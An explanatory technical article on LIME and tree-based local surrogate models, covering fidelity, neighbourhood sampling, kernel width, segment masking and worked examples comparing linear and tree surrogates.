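# Fidelity and the range of explanations in local surrogate models: LIME and its tree-based variants

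## What a local surrogate explanation is

A local surrogate explanation uses a second, much simpler model to explain one prediction of a machine-learning model. The model being explained is called the black box, and might be a neural network or a random forest of a thousand decision trees. The person explaining it sends it inputs and reads its outputs, without using its internal workings. They then fit the simpler model, called the surrogate, to imitate the black box, and read the explanation from the surrogate. The surrogate therefore has to be something people can read, such as a short weighted sum or a small decision tree.

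The Alan Turing Institute's *Surrogate Models*, a page in a catalogue of techniques for assessing AI systems, distinguishes global surrogates, which approximate a model's entire behaviour, from local ones, which approximate it around particular inputs. A regulator auditing a lending model would want a global explanation, while an applicant whom the model turned down would want a local one. The two explanations can differ because a feature that matters a great deal across all applicants may be irrelevant to this one. Local approximation is also easier. A small tree is unlikely to reproduce a large image classifier's behaviour on every photograph, but it may come close on altered copies of a single photograph.

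Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this sort, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME). "Model-agnostic" means that it works with any black box. In one example, they applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. The explanation helped reveal that the classifier had learned a quirk of the data, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

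### How LIME works

LIME first describes the input through interpretable features, which are parts a person can recognise. These are words for a text, segments (patches of neighbouring, similar pixels) for an image, and the ranges into which the values fall for a row of a table. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0), and all of them are on in the original input. With d features there are 2^d on/off combinations. The procedure then has five steps.

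1. Switch features off at random to make altered copies of the input. In a text this means deleting words; in an image, painting over segments.
2. Send every altered copy to the black box and record the output, usually the probability of one chosen class.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, so that copies with few changes count for more. A setting called the kernel width fixes how quickly the weight falls off.
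4. Fit a sparse linear model to the recorded outputs. "Sparse" means that at most K features, a number the user picks, have a coefficient other than zero.
5. Read the coefficients. A positive one marks a feature whose presence raises the probability of the class, a negative one a feature whose presence lowers it.

The altered copies and their weights together make up the neighbourhood.

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* applies these steps to a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a spam filter gives a spam probability of 0.99. Molnar lists five variations with words missing. Those that keep "channel!" still score 0.99, and those without it score 0.17. Molnar weights each variation by its closeness to the original, measured as the share of words kept, so a variation missing one of the seven words gets a weight of 0.86 and one missing three gets 0.57.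 The fitted surrogate has a large positive coefficient on "channel!" and zero on "visit" and the smiley, so it attributes the high spam probability to "channel!".

The time needed to explain a prediction depends on the number of altered copies and on how long the black box takes to process each one. With 5,000 copies, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction of a thousand-tree random forest on a laptop in under three seconds. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image network took them around ten minutes.

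### The objective

In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input, f is the black box, and f(x) is the prediction to be explained. G is a family of simple models, such as all linear models over the interpretable features, and g is a candidate surrogate from G. The function πₓ measures how close an altered copy of x is to x. L is the fidelity loss, which grows as the outputs of g move further from those of f near x. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of non-zero coefficients if g is linear or the depth if g is a tree. The argmin is the g with the smallest total of L and Ω(g), and this g is ξ(x), the explanation of x.

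For the loss, Ribeiro and colleagues use a weighted sum of squared differences:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each copy, the black box receives z, the altered text or image, while the surrogate receives only z′, a list of zeros and ones that records which features are on. The copy's weight is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance measure and σ is the kernel width.

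In practice, LIME does not trade fidelity for simplicity, even though its objective adds a complexity penalty, Ω, to the loss. Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) set Ω to infinity for any linear model with more than K non-zero coefficients, which turns the penalty into a cap. Molnar notes that LIME minimises only the loss and leaves the complexity to the user. Searching every possible set of K features would still take too long, so Ribeiro and colleagues pick the features with Lasso, a form of regression that drives weak coefficients to zero, and then fit their coefficients by weighted least squares.

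The LIME package differs from the paper in some details. According to its documentation, it uses ridge regression by default, which shrinks all coefficients a little, and Lasso is one of several options for choosing features. The package also fits an intercept, a constant term. The paper's formula for the surrogate has no intercept, which, read literally, would force the surrogate's output to zero whenever every feature is off.

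The objective does not require G to be the class of linear models. Ribeiro and colleagues name decision trees as another possibility. They concede that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest that an estimate of fidelity could guide the choice between families, but leave this to future work. Sokol and Flach (2020) use trees as the surrogate in *LIMEtree*.

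### A black box with three segments

A small example shows where the families differ. Suppose an image has three segments, with a dog in each of the first two and grass in the third, and the black box outputs the probability of "dog". The output is 0.9 if segment 1 or segment 2 is on, and 0.1 if both are off. Segment 3 has no effect. With d = 3 there are only eight combinations, so sampling is unnecessary.

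| Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Black box output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

LIME would give the top row, which is the original image, the most weight and the bottom row the least. In this example all eight rows have equal weight, so the arithmetic is easy to check by hand.

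### Regression trees and the size of the error

A regression tree sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no tests, called splits. With on/off features, each split tests whether a given feature is on. An input follows the splits down to a leaf, and the tree outputs the same number for every input that reaches that leaf. The tree's depth is the largest number of splits on any path from the top to a leaf.

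The squared error of such a tree on one input is the square of the difference between its output and the black box's, and the mean squared error is the average of this over a set of inputs. *Decision Trees*, part of the user guide to the Python library scikit-learn, describes how to fit a tree under this measure. Each leaf predicts the mean output of the training examples that fall into it. The algorithm grows the tree greedily, choosing at each point the split that reduces the error most, without looking further ahead.

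A tree with no splits predicts one number for all eight rows in the table above. The best choice is the mean output, 0.7, which gives a mean squared error of 0.12. Splitting on segment 3 doesn't reduce the error, because both halves still average 0.7. Splitting on segment 1 reduces it to 0.08. The four rows with segment 1 on go to a leaf with the value 0.9, which matches their outputs exactly. The other four go to a leaf with the value 0.5, the average of two outputs of 0.9 and two of 0.1. Splitting on segment 2 would reduce the error by the same amount, so the algorithm could choose either.

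An error of 0.08 is hard to judge without knowing how much the outputs vary in the first place. R², the coefficient of determination, puts it in proportion:

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

Both sums run over the same inputs, and f̄ is the mean of the black box's outputs on them. If the inputs are weighted, the weights enter both sums and the mean. R² is 1 when the surrogate matches the black box on every input, 0 when it does only as well as the constant f̄, and negative when it does worse. For the tree with one split, R² is 1 − 0.08/0.12, or about 0.33. For each explanation, the LIME package returns an R², the intercept, the coefficients and the surrogate's output for the original input.

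Fidelity is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black box's on a stated set of inputs, and it can be measured with mean squared error or R². It depends on which inputs are in the set. For example, the one-split tree is perfect on the four rows where segment 1 is on and poor on the other four. Full fidelity means exact agreement on a stated finite set, usually all 2^d combinations, and does not guarantee agreement on any other photograph. Molnar's chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* distinguishes fidelity from accuracy, which is how well an explanation predicts unseen data. A faithful surrogate also reproduces the black box's errors, such as classifying a cat as a dog.

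### Capacity, expressiveness and the types of explanation

Two further properties of surrogates, capacity and expressiveness, are easy to confuse. Capacity is the range of functions that a form of surrogate can represent. A linear model has very limited capacity because it adds a fixed amount for each feature that is on, regardless of the other features. A tree gains capacity with every level of depth. Expressiveness is the range of explanation types that an explainer can truthfully give. Some authors say "expressive" when they mean capacity. Molnar's evaluation chapter uses "expressive power" in a sense closer to this one, for the form of explanation that a method can generate, such as if-then rules or a weighted sum, and treats fidelity as a separate property. Expressiveness as defined here requires both expressive power and fidelity, because a rule is of little use if it is false of the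 black box.

The types in question are these:

- Feature influence: a number for each interpretable feature that gives the size of its effect on the output and, in LIME's case, the direction.
- Tree diagram: a drawing of the surrogate tree with its splits and leaf values.
- Decision rule: the conditions along one path from the top of a tree to a leaf, with that leaf's output.
- Exemplar: another input that falls into the same leaf, offered as a similar case.
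- What-if answer: the output for an alteration that the user chooses.
- Counterfactual: a statement of what would have to change in the input for the prediction to change.

Sokol and Flach derive all six from a single tree, with feature importance instead of LIME's signed coefficients. They class the importance figures and the diagram as descriptions of how the black box behaves in a region, and the other four as explanations of a particular prediction. The later journal version, *LIMETREE* (2025), claims that surrogates based on linear models can offer only feature influence. That seems slightly too strict about the form of explanation, because a linear model returns a number for any list of zeros and ones and so can be used to answer what-if questions, although the number may not be right.

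Statements read from a tree can also be false of the black box. The tree with one split gives the rule "if segment 1 is on, the output is 0.9", which is true in all four cases it covers. It also gives the rule "if segment 1 is off, the output is 0.5", but the black box never outputs 0.5. If only segment 1 were off, the tree would predict 0.5, whereas the black box would output 0.9. The tree's importance figures would be zero for both segment 2 and segment 3, although segment 2 affects the black box's output exactly as much as segment 1 does. All of these statements are correct readings of the tree, but only the first is true of the black box. Linear surrogates, shallow trees and deep trees therefore all raise the question of which of the statements a person can read from them are also true of the black box.

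## Choosing the features and the neighbourhood

Before fitting a surrogate, the user must choose what its features represent and which altered inputs to fit it on. Both choices affect whether conclusions drawn from the surrogate are true of the black box. A surrogate can match every recorded output of the black box and still mislead if those outputs came from inputs that have little to do with the user's question.

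### Words, segments and ranges

Sokol and Flach (2024), in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI*, compare how explainers build on/off features for text, images and tables. Text is the easiest because text classifiers usually accept inputs of any length, so a word can be switched off by deleting it. How the text is split still matters, since a feature can also be a word stem or a short phrase. If every feature is a single word, "not" and "good" are switched on and off separately, so a user who cares about the phrase would do better to make "not good" one feature.

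For images, an algorithm such as quick shift divides the picture into segments. The segments tend to follow edges in the picture, which may not outline anything a person would name. LIME paints over segments instead of deleting them because an image classifier needs a value for every pixel.

Once the user has chosen how to split the input and what replaces hidden segments, text and image features are deterministic, meaning that each list of zeros and ones corresponds to exactly one altered input. In the example with three segments, the list 1, 0, 1 always produces the same picture, for which the black box outputs 0.9. Trees that exactly match the black box rely on this property.

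Features are harder to choose for tables. LIME cuts each numerical column into ranges and sets a feature to 1 if the value falls in the same range as the explained case's value, and to 0 otherwise. For example, if the explained food has 70 g of sugar per 100 g and the ranges meet at 40 g and 80 g, values of 45 g and 75 g both become 1. Values of 5 g and 95 g both become 0, although the first is far below 70 g and the second is above it.

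This mapping is many-to-one. To turn a 0 back into a value the black box can process, LIME picks one of the other ranges at random and draws a value from it, so two altered rows with the same zeros and ones can get different outputs from the black box. For example, the black box might rate the food with 5 g of sugar as healthy and the one with 95 g as unhealthy. The surrogate receives a 0 for both and has to return the same number. A surrogate with more capacity would do no better, because the encoding removes the difference before the data reach it.

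Sokol and Flach suggest sampling rows in their original values, converting each row to a list of zeros and ones, and recording which row produced which list. This avoids the random step, but two rows with different outputs can still share a list. The sample also no longer concentrates around the explained case by itself, so the user has to arrange that.

Better ranges also help. By default LIME uses quartiles, which put a quarter of the training examples into each range regardless of where the black box's output changes. Sokol and Flach compared quartiles with ranges learned by a decision tree on four public datasets, measuring how uniform the target values were within each box (one combination of ranges). On the Boston house price data, a tree with 80 leaves did better than 441 quartile boxes. They used the true labels instead of a black box's predictions, so the result concerns how well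 each method follows a pattern in general.

### What to paint over a hidden segment

The first manuscript of *LIMETREE* shows how much the colour used to cover segments can affect a prediction. The Inception v3 network classifies a photograph of a husky as "Eskimo dog" with a probability of 83%. Sokol and Flach covered all of the photograph's 11 segments except segment 3 in two ways, so the list of zeros and ones was the same for both altered images. When they painted each covered segment with its own mean colour, the probability of "Eskimo dog" was 77%. When they painted the covered segments black, it was 9%, and the network gave higher probabilities to "Siberian husky" (59%) and "chihuahua" (17%).

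LIME's explanation also changed. With mean colours, segments 3 and 7 had coefficients of 0.409 and 0.326. The coefficients were 0.299 and 0.332 with black, on the same sample of on/off lists, so the two most important segments swapped ranks.

Mean colours hide very little in this photograph because they turn the covered part into a coarse mosaic in which the dog's outline remains visible. Sokol and Flach later repeated the test with only segment 4 uncovered, and the probability was 78% with mean colours and 15% with black. When they gave each covered segment its own random colour, which carried no information about the original, the probability was still 56%, probably because the edges between the segments trace the shape of the dog.

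To test whether this held for other pictures, Sokol and Flach ran Inception v3 on photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They cut each photograph into between 5 and 40 segments and covered growing numbers of them in 11 different ways, with 100 random patterns at each step. Filling segments with their mean colour consistently changed the network's prediction least. The gap widened as the segments got smaller, since a small patch is often nearly one colour. The other ten ways performed about equally well on average, but the choice between them can still matter for a given picture, since white paint, for instance, would hide little in a winter scene.

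Sokol and Flach use these findings to question a famous demonstration by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which LIME indicated that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A snowy segment painted in its mean colour is an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so LIME could hardly measure the effect of removing it. This criticism of the method is fair, but it does little to weaken the conclusion. Replacing snow with a similar-looking patch should make the snow seem unimportant, and LIME gave it a lot of weight anyway. Ribeiro and colleagues had also chosen the training photographs so that the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not.

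A surrogate can therefore be faithful to the black box only under one way of hiding features. Suppose the outputs in the three-segment example came from painting hidden segments black. If the segments were filled with mean colours instead, the two dogs might still be recognisable as blurs, and the probabilities in the bottom two rows of the table might be 0.7 instead of 0.1. A surrogate that matched the first table exactly would be wrong about the second. The statement "Without segments 1 and 2, the probability falls to 0.1" is about a picture in which those segments are black.

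### Sampling, distance and kernel width

LIME switches each segment on or off with equal probability, so in an image with 20 segments the typical altered copy has ten hidden. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, found that on ImageNet the distance between such copies and the original was about 0.7 times the norm of the original's pixel vector. Most of the copies are therefore far from the input, and only the weights placed on them make the surrogate local.

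For images, the first manuscript of *LIMETREE* gives the weight of a copy as

weight = √exp(−(D/w)²)

where w is the kernel width, 0.25 by default, and D is the distance between the copy's list of zeros and ones and the original's list of ones. The square root is absent from the formula in LIME's original paper, so the same width gives a slightly different weighting there. With cosine distance, which depends on the angle between the two lists, D = 1 − √(k/d) when k of the d features are on.

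In the three-segment example, a copy with one segment off has k = 2 and d = 3, so D = 1 − √(2/3) = 0.184, D/w = 0.73 and the weight is 0.76. A copy with two segments off has a weight of 0.24. If all three are off, the angle is undefined, but treating D as 1 gives a weight of 0.0003.

These weights change the statements a surrogate supports. With equal weights, the tree that splits once on segment 1 gave the rule "if segment 1 is off, the output is 0.5". Under the weights just calculated, the copies in which segment 2 keeps the output at 0.9 count for more, and the leaf value rises to 0.75, which, like 0.5, the black box never outputs. The tree's mean squared error falls from 0.08 to 0.03, mainly because the rows with an output of 0.1 now have little weight, but its R² also falls, from 0.33 to 0.14.

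Reducing the width to make an explanation more local does not necessarily improve it. In *s-LIME*, Gaudel and colleagues (2022) applied tabular LIME to a random forest trained on wine data. At a width of 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Raising the width from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features.

Tan and colleagues attribute explanations close to zero to the penalty that LIME's ridge regression puts on large coefficients. When nearly all the copies' weights are close to zero, so is the loss, and the regression minimises the sum of loss and penalty by keeping the coefficients small. They calculate that at a width of 0.25, a copy with one hidden segment has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one with 10 of 20 segments hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. However, these figures measure distance by the number of hidden segments. With the cosine formula above, the copy with half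 its segments hidden has a weight of about 0.50, so the extreme form of the problem depends on the distance measure as much as on the width.

GLIME, an alternative to LIME, draws nearby copies of the input more often, whereas LIME draws mostly distant copies and then gives them little weight. In the version of GLIME closest to LIME, each segment is kept with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width, and all copies have equal weight. With unlimited samples, this version and LIME would give the same explanation.

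To compare LIME and GLIME on limited samples, Tan and colleagues took one image from each of 100 ImageNet classes and ran each method with ten random seeds. They measured how much the 20 highest-ranked segments overlapped between runs by dividing the number of segments in both lists by the number in at least one. At a kernel width of 0.25, LIME's overlap was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 perturbed copies, while GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400. LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5.

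The result at a width of 0.25 is weaker evidence for this version of GLIME than it looks. At that width, the formula keeps each segment on with a probability of about 0.9999999, so several hundred draws from an image with 20 segments would almost certainly all be the original image. Explanations fitted to them would be perfectly stable but would contain no information about the segments. At a width of 1, the probability is 0.73 and the sample is more useful, so GLIME's advantage over LIME in the number of copies needed is more persuasive at widths like this.

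Tan and colleagues also propose a version that adds random noise to the input itself. It hides no segments, so the user doesn't have to choose a colour to cover them. But without on/off combinations of segments, its surrogate can't show what happens when a particular segment is missing.

### How a width can cancel a feature

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, analysed tabular LIME mathematically when the black box is itself linear, which ought to be the easiest case for a linear surrogate. They proved that, given enough samples, each surrogate coefficient is close to the black box's slope for that feature multiplied by a constant. A feature with no effect therefore correctly gets a coefficient near zero. But the constant differs between features and depends on the kernel width.

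In one experiment, the black box had ten features but used only two, computing 10x₁ − 10x₂. At a width of 1 and with 10,000 samples, the surrogate's coefficients for these were about 11.4 and −4.1, although the two features matter equally. At a width of 0.53, the first coefficient remained but the second disappeared.

The cancellation comes from the way LIME merges ranges. Suppose the sampled values of a feature follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the explained case has the value ξ, in a range from q₋ to q₊. Garreau and von Luxburg weight each sample by exp(−D²/2ν²), where D is its distance from the explained case and ν is the kernel width. The weighted values again follow a bell curve, with a centre somewhere between μ and ξ. If this centre falls exactly in the middle of the range, values inside the range have the same average as values outside it. The black box's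 average output is then the same whether the feature is on or off, and the coefficient is zero however steep the slope. This happens when

ν² = σ²(2ξ − q₋ − q₊) / (q₋ + q₊ − 2μ)

provided that the right-hand side is positive. With μ = 0 and σ = 1, for example, the range just above the median runs from 0 to about 0.67. If the explained case has the value 0.5, the feature vanishes at a width of about 0.69. At slightly larger widths its coefficient has the same sign as the slope, and at slightly smaller ones it has the opposite sign.

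This can happen even when the surrogate works as designed, because its coefficient compares one range with everything outside it, above and below, and the two sides can cancel. A user who concludes from the coefficient that the feature has no influence on the black box would be wrong. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the surrogate's output for the explained case generally has an error that more sampling does not remove.

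Their proof leaves out the ridge penalty and measures distance in the original values, whereas the LIME package measures it on the zeros and ones. The follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), extends the analysis to the package's default weights and to arbitrary ranges. It confirms that features the black box ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise.

The composition of the sample affects the explanation even without a kernel. Sokol and Flach derived the coefficients of an unpenalised linear surrogate for tabular data and found that they depend on how many sampled rows fall into each group of boxes and on the black box's average output there. Someone who controls the sample could therefore change the explanation by adding rows to particular boxes, without changing the black box.

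### Moving the neighbourhood to the decision boundary

The methods described so far centre the neighbourhood on the input. For a classifier, it can instead be centred on the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. If a bank's model firmly rejects an applicant, it may also reject all similar applicants, so a sample of them would contain little information about what would lead to approval.

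Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, search in a growing sphere around the input until they find a point that the black box assigns to another class. They then sample uniformly from a second sphere centred on that point and fit the surrogate there. They compared this method with LIME on random forests of 200 trees, using both LIME's default kernel width and a width tuned for each dataset.

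For the test, they drew new points from a sphere around the original input whose radius was 5% of the distance to the farthest example in the dataset. They scored each surrogate by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random point from one of the black box's classes above a random point from the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Dataset | LIME, default width | LIME, tuned width | Sample centred on the boundary |
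|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the kernel width barely helped, and made the results slightly worse on the tennis data, while moving the centre of the sample helped everywhere. This is good evidence that a kernel cannot make up for sampling in the wrong place. The evidence is limited, as Laugel and colleagues acknowledge, because a small test sphere may not reach the boundary, and AUC is undefined when every point belongs to the same class.

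*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) places the entire training sample at the decision boundary. It adds a little noise to the input to get a set of nearby points. From each point, it runs an adversarial attack, a search for the smallest change that flips the predicted class, and then a second attack that flips it back. This gives a pair of points close together on opposite sides of the boundary. The surrogate is a logistic regression, a linear model for class probabilities, fitted to these pairs.

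Khadka and colleagues tested four variants, each using a different kind of attack, on six datasets and three types of neural network. The best variant had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. One of the four variants scored highest in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network. The gap was largest for a simple network trained on forest-cover data, where the best variant scored 0.972 and LIME scored 0.026.

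These averages exaggerate what a user of a true black box would gain. Three of the variants need the network's gradients (how its output responds to tiny changes in the input), which such a user does not have. The variant that needs only outputs averaged 0.831 and took two to four seconds per explanation, against 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME. Khadka and colleagues also scored each method on points from its own neighbourhood. R² depends on how much the outputs vary among the test points, so part of the gap may reflect easier test points. The comparison by Laugel and colleagues is smaller but fairer in this respect, because it used the same kind of test sphere for all three surrogates.

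A surrogate fitted at the boundary also provides different information from LIME's surrogate. Its coefficients indicate which features separate the two classes near the closest point where the prediction changes. This is useful to an applicant who wants to know what would have to be different to get another decision. It is less useful to someone who wants to know which parts of a photograph raise the probability of "dog" from 0.8 to 0.9, since the predicted class doesn't change.

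### Whether altered inputs resemble real ones

Most of these methods run the black box on inputs it may never receive in use. Few photographs contain segment-shaped black patches, and text with words deleted at random is often ungrammatical. When the network in the husky example gives 17% to "chihuahua", it may be responding to the patches as much as to the part of the dog that remains. The problem is harder to notice in tables. *Regional Explanations* (2026) points out that LIME's usual sampling ignores dependencies between features, so it can produce an applicant who is 19 years old and has worked for 30 years. Each value is ordinary, but the combination is impossible, and the training data did not determine how the model should treat it. Sampling near the decision boundary does not solve this, because a sphere around a boundary point can also contain impossible applicants.

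A model can behave differently on altered inputs, such as a picture with segments painted black, than it does in use. How much this matters depends on what the user wants to claim. "With everything except segment 3 painted black, the probability is 9%" is true however odd the picture looks. "The network needs the rest of the picture to recognise the dog" is a stronger claim, and it may be wrong because the black patches themselves might have caused the drop in probability. Numerical tests can help measure how far altered inputs stray from real data.

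Some remedies make the altered inputs more natural. Sokol and Flach mention replacing a hidden segment with another object or with the expected background. Both are difficult to automate and work best when each segment is a complete object. The black box may also respond to the contents of the filled-in background.

Another approach is to train the model itself to handle inputs with missing parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model trained to reconstruct text in which markers replace some of the tokens (words or pieces of words). An input with some tokens hidden by markers therefore resembles its training data. This makes the marker a much better-founded way of switching a feature off than blacking out part of an image is for an image classifier. But the developer has to build this in during training,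 so it doesn't help someone who needs to explain the decisions of a lending model already in use.

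## Choosing between a linear model and a tree

After fixing the features and the neighbourhood, the user chooses the form of the surrogate. A linear model suits a black box that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, while a tree suits one in which a feature's effect depends on a few other features, so neither is more faithful in general.

### The linear fit of the three-segment example

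In the three-segment example, the black box outputs 0.9 if segment 1 or segment 2 is on, and 0.1 if both are off. A least-squares fit finds the intercept and coefficients with the smallest squared error. The fit is easy to do by hand when the sample contains every on/off combination once, with equal weight. Each coefficient is then the mean output with the segment on minus the mean output with it off.

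With segment 1 on, the output averages 0.9. With segment 1 off, it averages 0.5, so the coefficient is 0.4. Segment 2 has the same coefficient, and segment 3 has a coefficient of 0 because the mean is 0.7 either way. The surrogate's average output must also be 0.7. Each segment is on half the time, so the intercept is 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the surrogate is

g = 0.3 + 0.4z₁ + 0.4z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are 1 if the segment is on and 0 if it is off. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, derive an equivalent formula for LIME with a very large kernel width, at which all copies count equally. Each coefficient is twice the difference between the mean output with the segment on and the overall mean, which here is 2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4.

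A tree can do better with two levels of splits. It first tests segment 1 and outputs 0.9 if that segment is on. Otherwise, it tests segment 2 and outputs 0.9 if that segment is on and 0.1 if it is off.

| Segments 1 and 2 | Black box | Linear model | Tree with three leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| One on | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Both off | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The tree fits every row exactly. The linear model is off by 0.2 on every row, so its mean squared error is 0.04 and its R² is 1 − 0.04/0.12 = 2/3. For the untouched image it outputs 1.1, which cannot be a probability. The first manuscript of *LIMETREE* gives this as a reason to prefer trees, since a leaf's value is an average of probabilities and so always lies between 0 and 1.

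The linear model has twice the R² of the one-split tree, which scored 0.33. But the tree is exactly right on four of the eight rows, while the linear model is exactly right on none. A surrogate with a higher R² can therefore support fewer true statements about particular inputs.

The coefficients correctly show that segments 1 and 2 matter equally and that segment 3 doesn't matter. But reading segment 1's coefficient as "hiding segment 1 lowers the probability by 0.4" is wrong in every case. Hiding it changes nothing if segment 2 is on, and lowers the probability by 0.8 if segment 2 is off. The coefficient is the average of these two effects.

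LIME's default weights favour copies with few hidden segments, which brings the linear fit closer to the truth near the original image. The surrogate then outputs about 0.96 for the untouched image and 0.78 with segment 1 hidden, but its R² falls to 0.34. The three-leaf tree is exact under any weights.

### Features that overlap or work together

The two dogs are interchangeable, since either is enough for a high probability. Something similar seems to happen in the husky photograph. LIME's two most important segments, 3 and 7, are adjacent and have coefficients of about 0.41 and 0.33. Taken literally, the second coefficient means that uncovering segment 7 should raise the probability of "Eskimo dog" by 33 percentage points. Sokol and Flach found that uncovering it when only segment 3 was visible raised the probability by just 4 points, from 77% to 81%. The probability for the whole image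 was 83%.

The coefficient may still be a fair average. If segment 7 adds little when segment 3 is visible, it presumably adds much more when segment 3 is hidden. Filling segments with mean colours doesn't explain the gap between 33 points and 4, because LIME's coefficients came from copies filled in the same way. Sokol and Flach attribute the gap to the overlap between neighbouring segments and to the linear model, which cannot represent that overlap. They argue that fixing the problem requires replacing either the segments or the model.

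The reverse problem arises when a black box needs several features at once. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a simple detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a given shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the shape extends over p segments and hiding any of them darkens part of it. All p segments are on in one of every 2^p copies, or in one of every 2^(p−1) copies in which a particular segment is on. By the formula above, each of the p segments gets a coefficient of

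2 × (1/2^(p−1) − 1/2^p) = 1/2^(p−1)

LIME's coefficients for a handwritten digit, estimated from 1,000 perturbed copies, closely matched this. When an image has four segments and the output is 1 only if all of them are visible, the linear model gives each segment a coefficient of only 0.125, although hiding any one of them in the original image lowers the output from 1 to 0. The linear model's R² is 4/15, or about 0.27. A tree that tests the four segments in turn reproduces the output exactly with five leaves.

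*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) applies LIME to a black box that is a small decision tree. The tree outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". LIME gives these three words large coefficients and the other 32 words in the review being explained coefficients near zero. The largest coefficient goes to "food", the word at the top of the tree. This is reassuring if the user only wants to know which words matter.

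A linear model is less helpful for finding out how the words combine. If each word were on or off with equal probability, the coefficients would be 0.75 for "food" and 0.25 each for "everything" and "about". A scoring rule that added up these amounts would have the same coefficients, but under that rule "about" would raise the score even without "everything". In the black box, "about" has no effect unless "everything" is present and "food" is absent. A tree surrogate could show this directly.

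### Where a linear model is better

Now suppose the black box adds up separate contributions, and its output rises by the same amount, c, for each of the d segments that is on. A linear model with every coefficient equal to c is then exact.

A tree needs a great many leaves to match it. An input passes through at most k splits on its way to a leaf of a tree of depth k, so at least d − k segments remain untested. Each of these is on in half of the combinations that reach the leaf, which adds c²/4 to the variance of the black box's output there. These amounts add up because the segments vary independently. The leaf has only one value for all its combinations, so its mean squared error is at least (d − k)c²/4. The total variance is dc²/4, and therefore

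R² ≤ 1 − (d − k)/d = k/d

With eight segments, a tree of depth 3 reaches an R² of at most 0.375. With 20 segments, a tree needs a depth of 18 and 262,144 leaves to reach an R² of 0.9, while the linear model needs 20 coefficients and an intercept.

Tan, Agarwal and Yu (2021) use the same calculation of the variance within leaves in *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* to prove limits on how well trees can learn sums from noisy data. The limits arise because each leaf's value is an average over that leaf alone, so they hold even for a tree with the best possible splits, not just for one grown greedily. If segment 4 always adds 0.1, a linear model can learn this from the whole sample, whereas a tree has to learn it separately in every branch.

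In simulations with 50 features, of which 10 or 20 mattered, the error of random forests fell markedly faster than that of single trees as the sample grew. But random forests are too large to read as explanations, and so are boosted trees, which add many small trees together.

The contrast is usually less stark because contributions are rarely equal. If eight coefficients were 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and five of 0.02, a tree of depth 3 that tested the three largest would have an R² of 0.99, since each feature contributes to the variance in proportion to the square of its coefficient. Tan, Agarwal and Yu likewise find that their limits are weaker when a few features dominate.

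The second is LIME's cap on the number of features. When all d features contribute equally, a linear model restricted to K of them has an R² of K/d, which is no better than a tree of depth K. Limiting the explanation to three features therefore removes the linear model's advantage in fidelity, although three coefficients are still easier to read than the eight leaves of a depth-three tree.

Linear surrogates are also convenient because their explanations can be added. Apart from sampling noise and a small effect of the ridge penalty, LIME's explanation of the sum of two models is the sum of its explanations of each, as Mardaoui and Garreau prove for text and Garreau and Mardaoui for images. A random forest's output is the average of its trees' outputs, so LIME's coefficients for the forest are the average of its coefficients for the individual trees. Tree surrogates can't be added together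 without growing larger.

### Where both fail

Suppose the black box computes parity, outputting 1 if an even number of features are on and 0 if an odd number are. Switching any one feature always changes the output, yet a linear surrogate has an R² of zero. Whether a given feature is on or off, half of the combinations of the other features make the total even, so the mean output is 0.5 in both cases and the feature's coefficient is zero.

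Every tree of depth less than d also scores zero. The path to each leaf skips at least one feature, so the leaf contains equal numbers of even and odd combinations and has the value 0.5. A tree must reach depth d to do better, and it needs all 2^d leaves to be exact.

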